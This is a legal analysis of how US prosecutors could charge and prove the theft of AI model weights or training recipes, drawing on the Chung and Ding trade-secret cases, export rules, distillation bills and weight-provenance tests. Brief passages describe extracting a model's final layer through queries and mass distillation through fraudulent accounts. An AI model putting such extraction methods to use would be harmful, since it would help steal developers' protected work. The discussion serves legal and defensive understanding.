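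The new rule restricts access to chips instead. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of a chip's power, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule could hinder a buyer who had stolen a training recipe and wanted to use it to train a model, but one who had stolen the weights and rented a few servers to run them would be far below the threshold.

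Exporting weights can still require a licence even though they are no longer on the list, depending on who will receive them or how they will be used. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it did to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 over the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to deny access to foreign nationals anywhere in the world and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

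Most of the legal argument was about whether letting a foreigner use a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably is not. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released." Someone who types a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights or the source code. The essay accepts that access to the weights themselves probably is a release.

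The theory was doubtful when applied to Anthropic's customers, but it would fit a thief quite well. During those 18 days, an employee who gave the weights of Fable 5 to a Chinese citizen in San Francisco could have been making an unlicensed export to China. Prosecutors would still have had to prove that the employee knew about the restriction. Anthropic's withdrawal of both models on 12 June would have helped them, although the text of the letter was not public until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The defence would also have contested the letter's legal basis, because Commerce had cited a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries and applied it to nearly all foreigners. On 1 July the same act would have needed no licence on that ground, whereas the need for a licence to share rocket technology has not depended on the date in this way.

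### Company secrets as national defence information

The Espionage Act punishes people who mishandle information "relating to the national defense". The phrase does not mention classification, but earlier rulings required the government to have held the information closely, and in practice nearly every case has involved classified government material. None of Chung's papers was classified, and all came from a company. He faced no Espionage Act charge, and the dispute arose instead from his sentence.

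The federal sentencing guidelines had no guideline for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, so Carney had to use the closest one, which he decided was the guideline for gathering national defence information. Chung argued that it applied only to classified information or, failing that, only to information the government held. Graber rejected both arguments. For the guideline to apply, the information had to be nonpublic to some degree and relate to national defence, and Chung had to intend to benefit China with it. It did not matter whether the government or a contractor held the information.

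In October 2011, Chung's lawyer on appeal, John D. Cline, petitioned the court to reconsider. The Federation of American Scientists' *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info* describes his argument that no reported decision had ever read "national defense information" to include unclassified material that a private body had produced and kept. He warned that the same logic extended to the Espionage Act, so prosecutors could charge people outside government over unclassified company material. He argued that a change that large should be left to Congress and the Sentencing Commission. The government opposed the petition, and the court denied it on 16 December.

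Cline's warning was reasonable, but the ruling does not go as far as he feared. Graber was looking for the guideline closest to a different crime, and she wrote that she applied it "by analogy". She did not decide what prosecutors must prove in an Espionage Act trial, where a judge would still have to deal with the older rulings on closely held government information. But she took her reasoning from Espionage Act cases, including a 1941 Supreme Court decision, and a prosecutor could fairly ask a judge in California to apply it in an Espionage Act trial.

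A prosecutor might be tempted to try this argument with model weights, because they are secret, they belong to a private company, and the government has said that some models matter to national security. The argument would be strongest for a version that the armed forces had adapted or kept on a classified network, because the government itself would be holding the information closely. It looks weak for an ordinary commercial model, because the company decides who may see the weights and sells the model's abilities to the public. The June letter to Anthropic would help a prosecutor show a connection with defence, but its withdrawal after 18 days would help the defendant about as much.

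The question also matters to employees who want to report a suspected crime. The EEA gives them immunity if they report it in confidence, but only from liability under trade secret law. If a court treated weights or safety test results as national defence information, an employee who passed them to a lawyer could not rely on that immunity against an Espionage Act charge.

### Bills against model theft

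Congress spent much of 2026 on a different kind of taking called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. An outsider can do it by sending a model a very large number of questions. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a House bill, targets foreign groups that do this to closed American models, and calls the practice a "model extraction attack". Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session a week later, according to the think tank IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require official assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains.

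In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a House amendment with similar provisions. The amendment also describes training that follows the owner's terms as legitimate research, not an extraction attack. The bill was still not law in July. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) wanted changes so that it would not discourage legitimate research.

On 5 August, senators from both parties introduced a companion effort, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (U.S. Senate, 2026). In October, members of both parties proposed another bill, under which the federal standards agency NIST would write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

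The opening statements of both the House bill and the BLADE Act list model weights among the things foreign groups acquire through extraction attacks. That is a little misleading, since distillation copies what a model can do and leaves the thief with different weights. It also shows that the proposals address a different problem from that of an engineer who takes weights on a drive. Their assessments, public list and sanctions could put pressure on the foreign company that ends up with a stolen model, but prosecutors would still try the engineer under the EEA, as Congress amended it after Aleynikov went free.

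## Proving that weights or a recipe are a trade secret

A prosecutor who charges a completed theft under either section of the EEA must prove that the stolen information was a trade secret. When Chung appealed, the Ninth Circuit had never interpreted the Act's definition of a trade secret. Graber divided it into three requirements: the information is actually secret, its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has independent economic value because it is secret. She was guided by civil cases under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that many states have adopted and that Congress drew on for the EEA.

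Weights and recipes are both kinds of information that can be trade secrets. The legal definition covers all types of scientific, technical and engineering information, including formulas, processes, programs and codes, however the owner stores it. It does not require a human author, so weights can qualify even though a training run produced them and no engineer could say what most of the numbers mean.

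Congress has changed one part of the definition since Chung's appeal. In 2011 the information had to be something that "the public" did not generally know and could not readily ascertain, and the appeals courts had disagreed about that phrase. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 replaced "the public" with another person who could obtain economic value from the information. In an AI case that means rival developers, so a training technique that every large lab already uses is not a secret, even if it is obscure to everyone else.

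The 2016 Act also let owners sue in federal court under the same definition, so civil rulings now matter to prosecutors. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) reversed a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies, which makes components used to make computer chips, against its competitor XP Power. Faegre Drinker's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Trade Secret Burden of Proof, Vacates $40M Verdict* (2026) explains that the trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove the alleged secrets were "readily ascertainable" by proper means. That instruction followed California law, according to Fenton's *Not So Readily Ascertainable* (2026), but under the federal definition the owner has to prove that the secrets were not readily ascertainable.

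Prosecutors must prove every element of the crime, and after this ruling they would find it very hard to treat ready ascertainability as a defence for the accused to raise. They should expect to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a rival could not easily have obtained the weights or the recipe by lawful means. They cannot rely on Graber's opinion for this, because Chung never raised the point.

### One number on a slide

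A phased array antenna sends and receives through many small elements instead of a single dish. Boeing engineers had described their antenna for the shuttle at a NASA-sponsored conference that Boeing's competitors attended, and the two slide presentations in Chung's house contained similar material. But the slides also gave the proposed number of elements, which the engineers had not disclosed. Graber held that this was enough to support the finding that the slides contained secret information. Chung did not dispute that the lists of tasks and hours had never been public.

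A company can therefore publish most of a design and keep the rest as a trade secret, as AI developers routinely do. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 covers test results at length but leaves out the model's size, the computing power used, the data and the training method. An employee who took a document containing those details would be in much the same position as Chung with the slides. Meta disclosed more in its 2024 paper on Llama 3, which gives the final mix of training data: roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text. Meta can no longer claim those proportions as a secret, though it could still claim any mixes it tried, rejected and never described.

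The definition also includes compilations, so a recipe made entirely of published techniques can qualify if nobody outside the lab knows which ones the lab chose, in what order and with what settings. This is harder to argue to a jury than a single unpublished number. The defence can show a witness one paper after another until little of the recipe seems to be left. Graber cites an official comment on the model state law saying that anything printed in trade journals or reference books is readily ascertainable, and AI researchers publish a great deal. A prosecutor would do better to charge a few specific settings or results, and have an engineer testify that no paper contains them, than to charge the whole recipe.

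Secrecy is much easier to show for the weights of a closed model. The developer does not publish them, and customers who buy access to the model see only its answers. Cloud companies may hold a copy to run the model for their own customers, but an owner does not lose a trade secret by sharing it with a partner that has agreed to keep it confidential.

Outsiders can recover a small part of some models by querying them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also worked out the width of the internal layers, which is a fair equivalent of Boeing's element count. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. A defence lawyer could reasonably argue that the final layer of those models was readily ascertainable, but the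 method does not recover the layers beneath it, which hold most of a large model's weights.

### Guards, training and unlocked papers

Boeing did not keep any of the four antenna documents locked up, but guards checked identification at the entrance, and the company reserved the right to search employees' bags and cars. It trained employees not to share documents with outsiders and required them, including Chung, to sign confidentiality agreements. The two slide presentations had proprietary markings, but the two lists of tasks and hours did not. Graber held that these measures were enough for all four documents.

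She contrasted this with *Buffets, Inc. v. Klinke* (1996), a civil case under Washington state law about job manuals. The manuals were not trade secrets because the owner let employees take them home and never told them the manuals were secret. Several Boeing engineers testified that they could also take documents home, but only temporarily. Boeing's position was stronger because it had told its staff what to protect and expected the papers back.

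The large AI labs should easily meet that standard for their weights, at least if they do what they say they do, because they describe much stronger protections than Boeing gave the antenna papers. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time. Two people had to authorize access to the weights, and limits on how fast data could leave the secure systems were meant to make copying such a large file slow and conspicuous. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to its weights needed more than one person's approval and that its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses.

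The recipe is harder to protect than the weights. Parts of it sit in code, experiment logs, planning documents and chat messages, and researchers need to read one another's results. Some labs have begun to restrict access to this information too. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on a new model could discuss it only with colleagues who had been admitted to the project. But a lab that guards its weights may still leave its training notes open to the whole research staff, and prosecutors would have to prove that the lab took reasonable measures to keep secret whichever of the two they charged the defendant with stealing. If researchers also keep those notes on personal laptops with their managers' approval, the case starts to resemble that of the job manuals.

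Guards and signatures may not always be enough, as they were in Chung's case. In a civil case described in Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, allowed a claim about software code to proceed on the strength of confidentiality agreements and similar contract terms. It also said that courts must judge protective measures by the nature of the secret and its context. That standard could help or hurt a prosecution. A jury might expect much more care over a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars than over a list of engineering hours, and the defence could compare the lab's practice with what RAND and other outside specialists had recommended.

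A defendant could also use a lab's openness about its security against it. In the same month that Anthropic announced its controls, it narrowed the security standard behind them to exclude sophisticated insiders. A lawyer for such an insider would surely show the jury that document. Prosecutors could answer that the Act requires reasonable measures, which need not stop everybody, and that confidentiality agreements exist for people who have to be trusted with access. Boeing's gate checks did not stop Chung either. That answer seems right in law, though jurors might still wonder why a company with so much to lose had left sophisticated insiders out of its standard.

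### What a competitor could learn from a list of hours

To judge economic value, courts mostly look at the advantage that secrecy gives the owner over competitors, and some also consider what the information cost to develop. One of the decisions that Graber cited, *Trandes Corp. v. Guy F. Atkinson Co.* (1993), concerned object code, the form of a program that a computer can run but people cannot easily read. The court found that anyone with a copy "would have the means to offer much the same engineering services" as the owner. Weights fit that description closely, because a thief with suitable computers could offer much the same AI service as the lab without having paid for the training.

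The documents in Chung's case most like a training recipe are the two that listed the tasks and hours for installing the antenna. Neither contained a buildable design. Boeing was the only contractor for that work at the time, so no competitor could have used the lists to win the job, and NASA later dropped the antenna. Chung therefore had a reasonable argument that the lists had no value to anyone.

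Graber nevertheless found enough evidence of value in the testimony of Emad Farag, a Boeing engineer. Farag said that a competitor could study the lists to learn how Boeing did its engineering and how the costs of its different types of work compared, with implications "for everything else we're working on". A competitor might also bid for the installation work once Boeing's contract ran out, and Graber inferred that it could underbid Boeing on the tasks where Boeing looked least efficient.

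The equivalent at an AI lab would be a plan that lists the stages of a training run with the computing and staff time for each, or a log of experiments that includes the failures. A competitor would learn which stages the lab considers worth the money and which ideas to skip. This is a stronger case than Boeing's, because the large labs compete for the same customers now and each new training run gives a rival another chance to use the information. A prosecutor might be able to measure the benefit by training small models with and without the stolen technique and comparing how much computing each needs to reach the same result.

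A single number can have value for the same reason. The antenna produced heat that the shuttle had to get rid of before it re-entered the atmosphere, either with an active cooling system or by using fewer elements. According to Farag, the number in the slides showed that Boeing could do without the cooling system. The number also affected the cost of developing the antenna, for which Boeing did have competitors. A setting from a training run could be valuable if it showed that a large run stays stable without some expensive precaution, because a competitor who had the setting would save the cost of finding that out.

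Farag worked for the company that owned the secret, and the appeals court's test favoured the prosecution. Graber required only "some economic value". A jury hearing two experts disagree about a training log would not have to believe the one from the lab.

### Distillation

A rival may be able to approximate a closed model without stealing any files. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

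It is uncertain whether this is also trade secret theft. Since 2016 the Act has defined "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The definition excludes reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a product works by studying it. A distiller who buys access openly and trains on the answers has a good claim to that exclusion, even if the terms of service forbid training a competing model. That ban restricts how customers may use the answers but does not require customers to keep them secret. Opening thousands of accounts in false names looks much more like misrepresentation.

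A prosecutor would also have to say what secret the distiller acquired. The model's answers are not secret, since the company sells them, and the distiller never receives the weights. The most helpful precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a civil case about a database of life insurance prices. Anyone could get a free quote from a website that used the database, but the defendants had a hacker collect millions of quotes with an automated program. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the taking could be improper even though each quote was public. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated the database.

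Those defendants obtained a large part of the secret database itself, because every quote came directly from it. Sixteen million answers from a model do not reproduce any of its weights. A prosecutor might instead claim that the secret was the reasoning some models produce before they answer, which several developers withhold from customers. That would work only if the distiller had obtained that reasoning. An EEA case over distillation is therefore possible, but much weaker than one against an engineer who copied the weights file.

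In that engineer's case, distillation mainly helps the defence. If competitors can reproduce what a model does by querying it, the defence can argue that the stolen information was readily ascertainable, or that keeping it secret gave the company little advantage. The defence could also use the labs' own complaints, for example by cross-examining an executive who had told Congress that Chinese companies copy American models cheaply.

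Prosecutors have a good answer to this defence. The engineer took a particular set of numbers, and distillation produces different ones, usually in a weaker model. Information that takes millions of queries to obtain is also hard to call readily ascertainable. If the false accounts make distillation improper, it does not count, because the definition covers only what others could learn by proper means. The legal status of distillation could therefore affect the trial of someone who never distilled anything. A law that treated all distillation as theft would weaken the defence, while the House amendment's protection for research within the owner's terms leaves some of it in place.

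### Open models and old secrets

Developers who publish a model's weights give up any secret in them. Many companies train a published model further on their own data. Such a company can claim a secret only in its changes, much as Boeing could claim only what its engineers had left out at the conference. A prosecutor would need to separate those changes from the published model. If the company had altered every layer, the whole file would differ from the public one, but the defence could argue that most of the file's value came from the published model.

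When a competitor publishes a different model of similar quality, the closed model's weights are still unknown to outsiders, but they lose value because a buyer will pay less for stolen weights if a free download does nearly the same work. The stolen model may still be better at a few profitable tasks, and its weights would let a competitor study its weaknesses more closely than any customer could. Under Graber's approach, those advantages might well give the weights enough value to count as a trade secret. The defence would have its best chance with an older model that free ones had overtaken at every task.

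Because AI secrets age so quickly, the case can depend on the date for which prosecutors must prove the secrets' value. For a charge of copying, the natural date is the day of the copying. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* describes a May 2026 hearing at which Judge Chhabria took a similar view of when the theft happened. Ding had uploaded documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 and downloaded them to a personal laptop in December 2023. The judge said that each upload of different information could be a theft, but he did not see how moving the same files to another device could be a new one. On that view, it should not matter if the information is out of date by the trial.

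A possession charge is riskier than a copying charge. It helped Chung's prosecutors with the limitations period, but the papers also had to be trade secrets at some point within that period. The slides dated from 1999, and the period began in February 2003. Graber did not discuss whether the number of elements had lost its value by then, and Chung does not seem to have argued that it had. If Chung had argued this, Farag's testimony would have helped the government, since a company's working methods can stay valuable after any one project ends. An engineer who had kept the weights of a long-retired model for four years would have a better argument than Chung. Prosecutors with reliable evidence of the copying date should charge the copying as well.

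The definition of a trade secret helps prosecutors a little because it includes "potential" value. That would cover an unreleased model, and perhaps a technique that a lab had tested but not yet used. It is less likely to cover weights that nobody would pay for any more.

### The dispute over Google's documents

Ding's lawyers contested all three requirements. Prosecutors said he had copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, and alleged that 105 of them contained trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) divides the secrets into seven categories. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip: its internal specifications, the design of the machines and systems built around it, and the software that manages it. Two cover the machines and software for the graphics processing units that Google buys from another company. The last two cover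 a chip component and software for SmartNIC, a card that moves data quickly across a network.

Prosecutors tied Ding's counts to these categories, whereas each of Chung's espionage counts depended on a single document or email. A count based on a category can succeed even if the jury rejects most of the documents in it, and that seems to have happened here. The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents they found to be stolen trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Ding's lawyers later wrote that the jury had not found 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven, as MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026) reports. By their figures, the jury found 15 proven, which was evidently enough to convict him on every count.

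The defence called this the result of an "overambitious" prosecution. That is a fair criticism of the number of documents. In a case over a stolen recipe, a shorter list would give the defence fewer weak items to show the jury. Ding's lawyers had found some. In her opening statement for the defence, Lora Krsulich said that one of the items marked "Confidential" was an image of a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

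Krsulich also argued that much of the technology was already public in Google's patents. The defendants in *Liew*, the titanium dioxide case, had similarly asked the trial judge to tell jurors that information is known to the public once a patent contains it. The judge refused, according to JD Supra, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the trade secret convictions. Publishing a patent does end the secrecy of whatever it discloses, but jurors can usefully ask whether the stolen document contains details that the patent leaves out. Graber made the same comparison between the slides and the conference. Prosecutors called an MIT computer science professor to help show that Google's technology was nonpublic and extremely valuable, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

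The two sides described Google's security very differently. The indictment lists guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor authentication and logs of file transfers. Google also limited network access for employees who travelled to China, and an automatic alert warned its security team if an employee's badge and login were used in different places. Employees signed confidentiality agreements and took security training. The indictment also states that only employees whose work related to the seven categories could access them.

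The defence said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that nobody at the company seemed to understand the labelling system. MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025) reports that before the trial Chhabria allowed the defence's expert on trade secret protection, the lawyer James Pooley, to discuss best practices and the trade-offs that companies face, but not Google's own practices.

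The figure of 160,000 was probably the defence's best point, because one measure courts look for is limiting access to those who need it. Given that figure, the indictment's description also seems too generous to Google. But everyone in that group who worked for Google had signed an agreement to keep its secrets, and the company's monitoring went far beyond anything Boeing did for the antenna papers. Ding copied text into a notes application before uploading it, and prosecutors argued that he did this to get round the monitoring. Jurors could reasonably have concluded that Google's safeguards were real, though imperfect.

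Krsulich said that the value of Google's system came from the billions of dollars the company had put into it, and compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle. Prosecutors replied that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google had spent more than ten years developing. The defence's technical expert testified that nobody could replicate the technology from the documents. *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* (Miller, 2026) reports that he also accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors.

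That concession badly weakened the puzzle argument. Nobody could have built a shuttle antenna from the list of tasks and hours either, but the list still qualified as a trade secret because a competitor could learn something useful from it. The argument would be even weaker for someone who stole a complete set of weights, which need only computers and ordinary software to run. It fits a recipe better, because the thief would still have to get the chips and the data.

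The jury took three hours to convict Ding on all counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). On 29 June 2026, Chhabria refused to acquit him of the thefts or order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge as finding "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan", the company he was forming in China, when he uploaded "Google's trade secrets". That finding met section 1832's benefit requirement. Chhabria could acquit only if no reasonable jury could have found the charges proved, so he did not need to decide for himself which documents were secrets. He left the question of benefit to China's government for a later ruling. In August he threw out the espionage counts but said again that the evidence supported the theft verdicts,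 Reuters reported.

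## Proving that a file was taken and where a suspect model came from

Prosecutors proved Chung's possession with the papers found in his house and did not have to show when he took any of them from Boeing. The case against Ding depended on computer records, which showed the days on which he copied files. A theft of model weights should leave similar records. But if the weights reached a company abroad whose computers investigators could not search, the main evidence against that company might be the model it later released. Prosecutors would then need an expert to show that the released model came from the stolen one.

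### Ding's uploads

Ding took his material from Moma, Google's internal website. According to Eliot Chen's account of the trial for The Wire China (2026), he saved text and screenshots as notes on his work laptop and uploaded them as PDF files to a personal Google Drive account. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022, the same month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that then offered him a job. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 files, including 55 of the documents that prosecutors later charged as trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's indictment, he last uploaded files to that account on 2 May 2023.

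Logs can also show that someone else opened a file. In August 2023, while the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus was considering his application, Ding uploaded a video from his work computer and made it visible to anyone with the link. Logs showed that a MiraclePlus executive opened it three days later. Prosecutors said the technology in the video was Google's. The video was not one of the charged secrets, but the log was a kind of evidence that Chung's prosecutors did not have for his last trip to China.

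### How Google found out

Google missed the main uploads for 19 months. One of its systems recorded about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and another about six million uploads and downloads. Matt Linton, of Google's security team, testified that the way Ding copied the files had made them harder for the software to flag.

In early December 2023 the team did notice 66 files that Ding had uploaded to a second personal account while he was in China. Some contained information about Google employees, which suggested that he might be changing jobs and planning to recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, spoke to him by video on 8 December, had him sign the statement that he had deleted everything, and closed the case.

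About three weeks later, somebody outside the company told Google that Ding had appeared on stage in Beijing as the head of his own start-up. Google cut off his access within about an hour and searched his network history, which showed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The next morning, Ding came in on a guest badge and repeatedly tried to log in. His laptop's log shows that he deleted thousands of PDF files and emptied the trash half an hour before Google locked the machine remotely.

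Deleting the files from the laptop left the copies in Ding's personal account. Google took back the laptop on 4 January 2024, and FBI agents searched his house on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing. A week later they used another warrant to get the contents of both accounts. The account he had used in 2022 and 2023 held more than 1,000 files of confidential information, so prosecutors could show both that the files had left Google's network and where they had gone. A judge excluded Ding's interview with agents on the day of the search because he could reasonably have believed that he was not free to leave, and the agents had not read him his rights.

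### Fourteen thousand pages or two thousand

Reports of the case give very different figures for what Ding took, mainly because they count different things. Courthouse News gives the total number of documents, while The Wire China gives page counts.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything that prosecutors said he uploaded from spring 2022 to spring 2023 |
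| More than 1,000 files | The indictment's count of confidential files in the first personal account |
| 105 documents | Those that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 2,425 pages | The pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 66 files | The separate uploads of December 2023 |

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives the total as "more than two thousand pages", which is almost certainly the 2,425 pages rounded down. Prosecutors therefore brought charges over about one document in twelve, or one page in six.

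The dates differ for a similar reason. Ding uploaded files from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, but the indictment charges him only for the period from 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023. The first and last batches probably contained none of the charged documents. His December 2023 download only copied material he already had, so it does not add to the totals.

### From a log entry to a person

A log entry identifies an account and usually a device. To connect those to a person, investigators combine several records:

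- Login records show which account was in use, from which device and network address, and whether the user passed a second identity check.
- Access records on the company's servers show which files the account opened or copied.
- Records from the laptop show what the user did with the files afterwards, including deleting them.
- Transfer records show when data left the network, how much of it there was and where it went.
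- The contents of the receiving account or drive show what arrived.

In Ding's case, many of the uploaded files had names that matched Google's internal codenames for its AI chips. Names and sizes are good leads, but a jury needs to know what was in the files. For weights, a forensic examiner can often show this with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash are identical for all practical purposes, so a match between the lab's weights and a file on the engineer's drive would be close to conclusive. If the engineer has saved the weights in another format, the hash changes and the examiner has to compare the weight values directly.

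Records like these are usually easy to put before a jury. Federal Rule of Evidence 902 lets a qualified person certify in writing that a system produces accurate records, or that a copy of a drive is exact, although the defence can challenge the certificate. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a map marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The defence can more easily dispute what the records mean than keep them out.

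Shared accounts are the most obvious weakness. Large training jobs often run under a team's or program's account, so a log showing that the account copied the weights could implicate a dozen people. Investigators then have to narrow the list with device records, building access records and messages from the same hour. Records tied to one person's credentials can also be misleading. On three days in December 2023, Google's badge records showed Ding at his California office while he was in China, and camera footage showed a colleague scanning his badge.

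Missing logs can do as much damage. When Google's investigators looked in December 2023, its records still went back to May 2022. If the company had kept them for only a year, it would have lost the records for the first three months of uploads, which covered at least 55 of the 105 charged documents. The FBI would still have found the files in Ding's account, but prosecutors would have had to rely on the account's own record of the upload dates, which might not have existed. A company in another country might never hand over such a record.

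Many logs are ambiguous when the suspect had authorized access. Ding's job allowed him to read the documents, so a record of him opening one proved very little. The important evidence was that the documents went to a personal account that Google did not control. An engineer whose job includes moving weights between the company's own computers will also leave a long record of innocent copies. To show that one copy was unauthorized, prosecutors would want a written rule about where weights may go, evidence that the engineer knew the rule, and a record of the file arriving somewhere else. Ding's lawyers told the jury that he kept personal notes to help him remember his work. Engineers do keep such notes, but a full copy of a frontier model would be harder to explain, because nobody needs one to remember their work.

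In many such cases, the records are never tested in court. For example, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area, pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, according to the US Department of Justice.

### A terabyte in an afternoon

A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at one byte each, would fill a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per parameter, the file size and copying time would double. Real connections seldom run at full speed, but the copying would still fit into a working day.

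Large files are easier to detect leaving a network. Ding's PDF files were small enough to go unnoticed among six million daily uploads and downloads, but very few employees have any reason to send a terabyte to an outside address. Monitoring the amount of data leaving the company should reveal such a transfer, although a busy lab also moves files of this size between its own data centres all day. Someone who reads the alert the next morning, however, will have excellent evidence and no way of getting the file back. If the lab limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, a hundredth of the speed in the example, the copying takes more than nine days, and an alert on the first day could prevent most of the loss. These measures do little to protect a training recipe, which may fit into documents no larger than Ding's.

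A two-hour theft also gives prosecutors far less evidence of intent. Ding's charged uploads ran for ten and a half months. At the end of the trial, the prosecutor Molly Priedeman compared them with his business activities and argued that he had uploaded more Google documents whenever investors asked for technical detail, Bloomberg Government reported. Copying done in one afternoon shows no such pattern, so evidence of the engineer's intent has to come from messages, job negotiations or preparations. These have to predate the copying, because Chhabria was unwilling to infer Ding's intent in April from his dealings in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

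### When prosecutors need proof of use

Neither EEA offence requires proof that the defendant used the secret. Ding's prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone, or even that he had opened them again after uploading them. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, stressed this in his closing argument, but the jury convicted Ding. Ding had also argued before the trial that economic espionage requires an actual disclosure, but Chhabria rejected that argument, Courthouse News reported. The theft convictions stood, but by sentencing the defence could seek a lighter sentence by citing the judge's own finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

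A company that knowingly receives stolen weights, with the intent the charge requires, is guilty whether or not it uses them. If investigators find the file on the company's servers, or a message arranging the delivery, they don't need to analyse any model. Without such evidence, they may have only the company's own product to examine. A model provenance test is designed to determine whether that product derives from the stolen weights.

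### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random numbers, and the finished weights keep traces of them. If two labs train on the same data but start from different random numbers, their weights will not match. If a lab starts from another lab's finished weights, its model inherits the traces in those weights.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test by using the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. Anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, and the model will give exactly the same answers. In its simplest form, the test has four steps:

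1. Assume that the two models are unrelated.
2. Measure how similar the owner's weights are to the suspect's, with the units in the order in which they stand.
3. Shuffle the owner's units and measure again, many times over.
4. Compare the results. If the models really are unrelated, the original order should do no better than a shuffled one.

If two models are unrelated, the original order has a one in 1,000 chance of beating all of 999 shuffled versions. Statisticians call this chance a p-value. To reach much smaller p-values without many more shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each unit with its closest match in the other model and check whether the matched units are in the same order in both models.

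Researchers tried the method on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all of them. Further training did not hide the relationship, even for Llemma, which was trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after Llama 2, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The most useful feature for a court is that the p-value depends only on assumptions about how the owner trained its model. The owner can give evidence about that, so the court doesn't have to rely on the suspect's account.

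That version works only if the suspect model's units are still in their original order and the two models have the same design. A second version lines the units up before comparing them. It no longer gives an exact p-value, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs behaved like p-values. It gave a value near zero for every related pair, even after Zhu and colleagues had retrained whole layers from scratch. It also shows which parts match. Zhu and colleagues used it to find the layers that Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B share, so it could help in a case against a company that had built only part of its model from stolen layers.

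Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from a different part of the model, the table that gives each token its own row of numbers. They calculate the rotation that best turns one model's table into the other's. For related models this rotation comes close to leaving everything in place, or to merely reordering the columns. They measure how close with a score, *c*, which for a perfect match equals the number of columns, *n*. The chance of unrelated models reaching that score is at most about

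*p* = *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

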